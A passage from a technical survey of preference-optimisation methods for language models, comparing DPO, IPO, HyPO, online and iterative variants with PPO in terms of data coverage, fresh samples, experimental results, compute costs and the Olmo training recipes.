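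- Measure the overlap between the two completions, and read the pairs at both extremes. Nearly identical pairs may contain no useful difference, and pairs with almost nothing in common may contain too many.
- Rank the pairs by difficulty, and read the worst ones before deleting anything. Gao and colleagues' full procedure costs about three extra passes over the data, but a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking worked only slightly worse for a 7-billion-parameter model than its own.
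- Train a small model briefly on the pairs, and again with all the labels reversed. Compare the lengths, formats and refusals of the two models as well as their scores. If both runs improve the benchmark by the same amount, the preferences are not what is improving it.

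## Who produced the completions: fixed data, the model's own samples and reinforcement learning

Direct alignment algorithms can train on completions from any source, but the source affects how good the trained model is. Completions are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise. PPO and similar reinforcement learning methods generate fresh on-policy completions throughout training. Ordinary DPO, IPO and ORPO use a fixed dataset. Even if its completions came from the starting model, they become less on-policy as training changes the model. In most controlled comparisons, fresh samples give better results, though often only slightly better.

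### Coverage

A dataset covers a policy well if its source could plausibly have produced the completions that the policy tends to give. One measure of this is the largest ratio, over all completions, of a completion's probability under the policy to its probability under the source of the data. In the running example the data contain only A and B, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that can give C. If the data had been sampled from the reference model, with its probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, no policy could have a ratio above 5.

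Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions. Global coverage limits the ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage limits it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Assuming that the reference model wrote the completions and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that

DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C_global · √ε

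RLHF's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C_local · √ε

The two constants are the limits on the ratio, and ε is the average squared error of the rewards on the reference model's completions (implicit rewards for DPO, the reward model's scores for RLHF). C_global is finite because a language model gives every completion a nonzero probability. But one 200-token answer with a probability of 4 in 10²⁰ pushes C_global above 10¹⁹, which makes the guarantee for DPO useless.

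RLHF needs less because its KL penalty applies to completions that the policy itself generates. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy can't exceed 2R/β.

DPO has no such limit. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.6 and C zero, and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low. At β = 0.1, A and B then have only 37% of the probability they should have, and the other 63% goes to C. The margin between A and B is still correct, so the loss is as low as it would be for the best policy. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the policy produces C and the reference model never does. Song and colleagues use an example like this to prove that neither DPO nor IPO can guarantee anything without global coverage.

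Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy PPO could reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, as do some policies that PPO could not reach. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data didn't cover that response. The reward model made similar errors on such responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

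These worst-case results show that the DPO loss permits a bad policy, but gradient descent may still find a good one. RLHF's guarantee also depends on the limit R, since a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would ruin RLHF too. The limit is realistic because developers usually clip or normalise the scores. Shared parameters can also help DPO. Song and colleagues show that with suitable features, DPO can make the best completion more likely even if it is missing from the data and both completions in the pair become less likely.

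### A KL penalty on fresh samples

If the missing penalty is the problem, a developer can add it back. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and samples new completions from the current policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. It needs no labels for the new completions and no reward model.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two sizes of Pythia, using GPT-4 as the judge. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For the smaller model, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. They acknowledge that PPO still has a higher win rate on the summaries. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. DPO lowered that model's MT-Bench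 score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

### Iterative DPO

The other common remedy is to bring the data closer to the model. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on completions like those in the preference data, and use the result as both starting point and reference model.
2. Have the current model write several completions to each prompt.
3. Label them with human raters, a reward model or a program, and form pairs.
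4. Train on the new pairs, make the trained model the new reference model, and return to step 2.

Training is iterative if each round uses a large batch of pairs, and online if the model generates new pairs for every update. Some developers leave the reference model fixed.

Xu and colleagues tested the steps on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They counted the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and used separate evaluation models to score the results.

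| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after more SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

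Each step made DPO safer, and by the second round it was as safe as PPO, though much less helpful. The iterative runs also replaced the dataset's labels with a reward model's, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh completions. Even without new samples, removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%. Then removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful.

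Updating the reference model each round weakens the effect of β. Each round keeps the policy close only to the previous round's model, so the changes add up. In the DPO section's example, with a reward of 0.1 for A and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.40 after one round. If the policy reaches the optimum every time, later rounds raise this to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.93, and the four rounds at β = 0.1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.025.

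### Online IPO

Fresh samples have an additional effect on IPO, because they change the policy that it aims for. Offline IPO favours completions with a high average win rate against μ, the fixed source of the data. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, replace μ with the current policy and leave the loss unchanged. For each prompt the policy writes two completions, a preference model trained on earlier comparisons estimates which one raters would choose, and the IPO loss uses that estimate. Training then settles only at a policy that satisfies

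π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β)

where P(y beats π) is the average win rate of y against the policy's own completions. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so it has to be the best response to itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models, a point at which neither can gain by changing alone. Each model's payoff is its win rate against the other, minus β times its own KL divergence, plus β times the other's. On average, an online IPO update moves the policy in the same direction as self-play in this game.

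The IPO section gave an example in which A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. With even sampling, IPO favours B because it beats C so often. At β = 0.01 and with a uniform reference model, offline IPO gives B nearly all the probability. Online IPO gives A 73% and B 27%, because C almost disappears from the policy's own samples and B's wins over C then have little effect.

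DPO has less to gain from new samples in this respect. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is an optimum for both online and offline DPO, so new samples affect only how closely training approaches that solution.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of several losses on summarisation. They used a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the judge. One of them, IPO-MD, samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. Nash-MD-PG is an earlier game-based method that updates the policy by reinforcement learning.

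| Online method | Win rate against DPO | Win rate against the reinforcement learning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| SLiC | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| DPO | – | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 48.0% | 72.9% |

IPO's lead over DPO is fairly convincing, because the team ran three seeds per method and searched the same regularisation strengths for both. The last column is much weaker evidence, because the reinforcement learning baseline was a simple policy-gradient method and the team chose its settings by comparing it with the SFT model. For the other methods, they picked the checkpoints that did best against that baseline.

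### Which samples to compare, and what happens after many rounds

A developer has options besides a fixed source and the policy's own samples. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove that if one completion beats every other, some sampling distribution μ lets IPO give it the highest probability. In the example above, A comes first as long as C makes up less than about 2% of the samples. The right μ depends on the preferences, which a developer doesn't know in advance, but sampling good completions more often helps. For some consistent rankings, though, no μ makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

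Sampling good completions more often also makes the policy more concentrated. Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are 1 for a very good completion, 0 for a good one and −5 for a bad one. The first two beat the bad one 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so IPO hardly distinguishes between them if μ consists mostly of bad completions. If μ contains only the two better ones, their average win rates differ by 23 percentage points.

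Over many rounds this can feed on itself. Chen and colleagues model repeated IPO with two settings. λ is the share of samples from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source. α is the weight of the current policy in the new reference model, with the rest on the original one. Each round then gives

log π_new(y) = α · log π_now(y) + (1 − α) · log π_ref(y) + (average win rate of y against μ)/β + constant

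(They use β for the inverse of this β.) Two things can go wrong. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can chase it forever. For three completions that each beat the next 90% of the time, with a uniform reference model and a uniform fixed source, the balanced policy is unstable when

α² + 0.16λ²/(3β²) > 1

With a fixed reference model (α = 0) and only on-policy samples (λ = 1), this happens when β is below 0.23. Above about 0.35, the policy is guaranteed to settle. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model (α = 1), any share of on-policy samples causes oscillation at every β.

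If preferences form a clear ranking instead, the policy can collapse onto the top completion. With α = 1, it eventually gives that completion all the probability. With a smaller α, other completions keep some probability, but their share shrinks as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. The remedies for both problems are a larger β, more samples from a fixed source and a reference model that stays closer to the original. Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions for DPO.

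The mathematics is sound, but the experiments give little evidence of how often these problems occur in language models. Chen and colleagues applied the formula 3,000 times to small tables of win rates for four answers each, without training a model. They derived the win rates from human scores in the HelpSteer dataset, but picked a quality such as helpfulness at random for each pair of answers, which can itself create cycles. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO ran for only four rounds. Collapse is a more realistic worry for online training, where the samples change with every update.

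### The same loss with different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of fresh samples, using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters and relabelled four public datasets. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a separate preference model, which then labelled the policy's own samples. Online training got a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the team tuned settings only for the offline runs.

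This is surprising, because both methods start from the same human judgments. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of completions | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The fixed completions are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than SFT |
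| The preference model judges pairs better than the policy does | Compare the policies' accuracy with their win rates | It does judge better, but accuracy hardly predicts win rate |
| Losses that compare two completions cause the gap | Imitate the better of two samples instead | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrinks slowly |

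The first row seems to contradict Song and colleagues, since the shuffled data contain everything the online policy ever wrote. But shuffling changed the order, so early in training the model learned from completions it would not yet write, and later it often learned from ones it would no longer write. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples need only be roughly current. Coverage explained more of the results in some conditions. Shuffled data matched online training when the model imitated the better sample, and with the IPO loss the gap between shuffled and online training shrank with larger policies on two of three tasks. Good coverage seems necessary for a guarantee, but in practice it isn't always enough.

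For developers who can't train online, the most useful result is that fixed pairs with at least one completion from the SFT model did better than pairs written by two later policies, even when those two differed a lot in quality. This limits delta learning, since a clear difference in quality helps less if the model would write neither answer. Developers should therefore sample at least some completions from the model they are about to train.

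### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on exactly the same pairs as DPO. The table gives average scores over eleven benchmarks, on which the SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
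| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average, while DPO's score varied by 6.3 points between datasets. PPO was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain some of their lead on reasoning.

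PPO can use resources that DPO can't. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8, and accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference labels. Using GSM8K's training questions as prompts, together with the large reward model, raised accuracy from 46% after SFT to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback slightly lowered the overall average.

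Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, it preferred PPO's answers in 36% and iterative DPO's in 28%. The difference was greatest for programming, where tests decided which programs were correct. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. An APPS problem counts as solved if any of five programs is correct. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that pass the public tests are then run on hidden tests.

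| | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

A score of zero after one pass means that DPO training had failed completely, and Xu and colleagues saw many meaningless fragments of code in the output. The data were far off-policy because the correct and incorrect programs came from the dataset. The data for iterative DPO on APPS were also partly off-policy, because the team used the dataset's solutions whenever the model failed to write a correct program. DPO can still work well on tasks with checkable answers, as it did on mathematics in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison.

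PPO also needed careful tuning. With a small batch and without two other refinements, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the SFT model solved. A developer using those settings would have concluded that DPO was better than PPO.

### When DPO does as well or better

The theory in Shi and colleagues' *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* predicts that DPO will do better when the reward model is weaker than the policy. They tested this with GPT-2-large on a safety dataset, using another model's score as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

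RLHF did better than online DPO with a perfect reward model and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was weakened too. The accompanying theory also includes a case where the policy and the reward model have the same limitations and online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO. In that case, fresh samples help DPO fit the reward on the completions the policy is likely to produce, whereas RLHF trains its reward model without regard to the current policy.

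Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs and found that the reward models judged answers better, by a margin that grew as the number of pairs fell. Their explanation is that a reward model only scores a finished answer, while a policy chooses one token at a time and so must also learn how good the rest of the answer is likely to be after each token.

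These experiments used only one 774-million-parameter model and three seeds, so they confirm the direction of the effects but not their size in modern models. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO with direct access to the true reward.

### What fresh samples cost

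| Method | Networks needed during training | New completions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Policy | None | Fixed pairs |
| DPO, IPO | Policy, reference model | None | Fixed pairs |
| HyPO | Policy, reference model | Throughout | Fixed pairs |
| Online DPO, online IPO | Policy, reference model, preference or reward model | Throughout | Every new pair |
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value model | Throughout | Every new completion |

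PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Ordinary DPO and IPO can save memory by storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, but this doesn't work for completions that haven't been generated yet.

Generating completions is slow because the model produces them one token at a time. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 chips for each online experiment and eight for each offline one. Their policy was tiny by current standards.

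Labels are the other major expense. Their default online run had 30,000 steps of 32 prompts, or 960,000 new pairs, far too many for human raters. A preference model can label the pairs cheaply, but the policy is then trained on that model's mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Iterative DPO is a compromise that uses a few large rounds, leaving time to collect human labels between them.

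### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some current recipes use both methods in sequence. One of the best documented is in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained its reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no learned reward model is needed. They report gains at every stage. They built the preference pairs using Geng and colleagues' delta learning, and credit these pairs with improving reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieved and preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

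The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, goes through the same three stages, but its DPO data serve a different purpose. They include multi-turn conversations, and the team controlled the lengths of the answers to encourage brevity. The model's answers stayed shorter through the reinforcement learning that followed. Using DPO for style and reinforcement learning for checkable tasks makes sense, because a program can check a sum or a piece of code much more easily than it can judge tone or verbosity.

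*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute's previous generation of models was trained in the same order, with DPO followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 1-billion-parameter model, that final stage raised the average of ten scores from 40.6 to 42.7. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 9.3 points, and two scores fell.

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, including repeated runs to choose settings, out of about 56 days for the whole model. Its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, improved on it with a longer reinforcement learning stage. The team also released research models, called RL-Zero, that skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so a DPO stage is not technically required. The Olmo recipes show that DPO is still useful in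 strong open models, but not how common it is in the leading laboratories' closed models.
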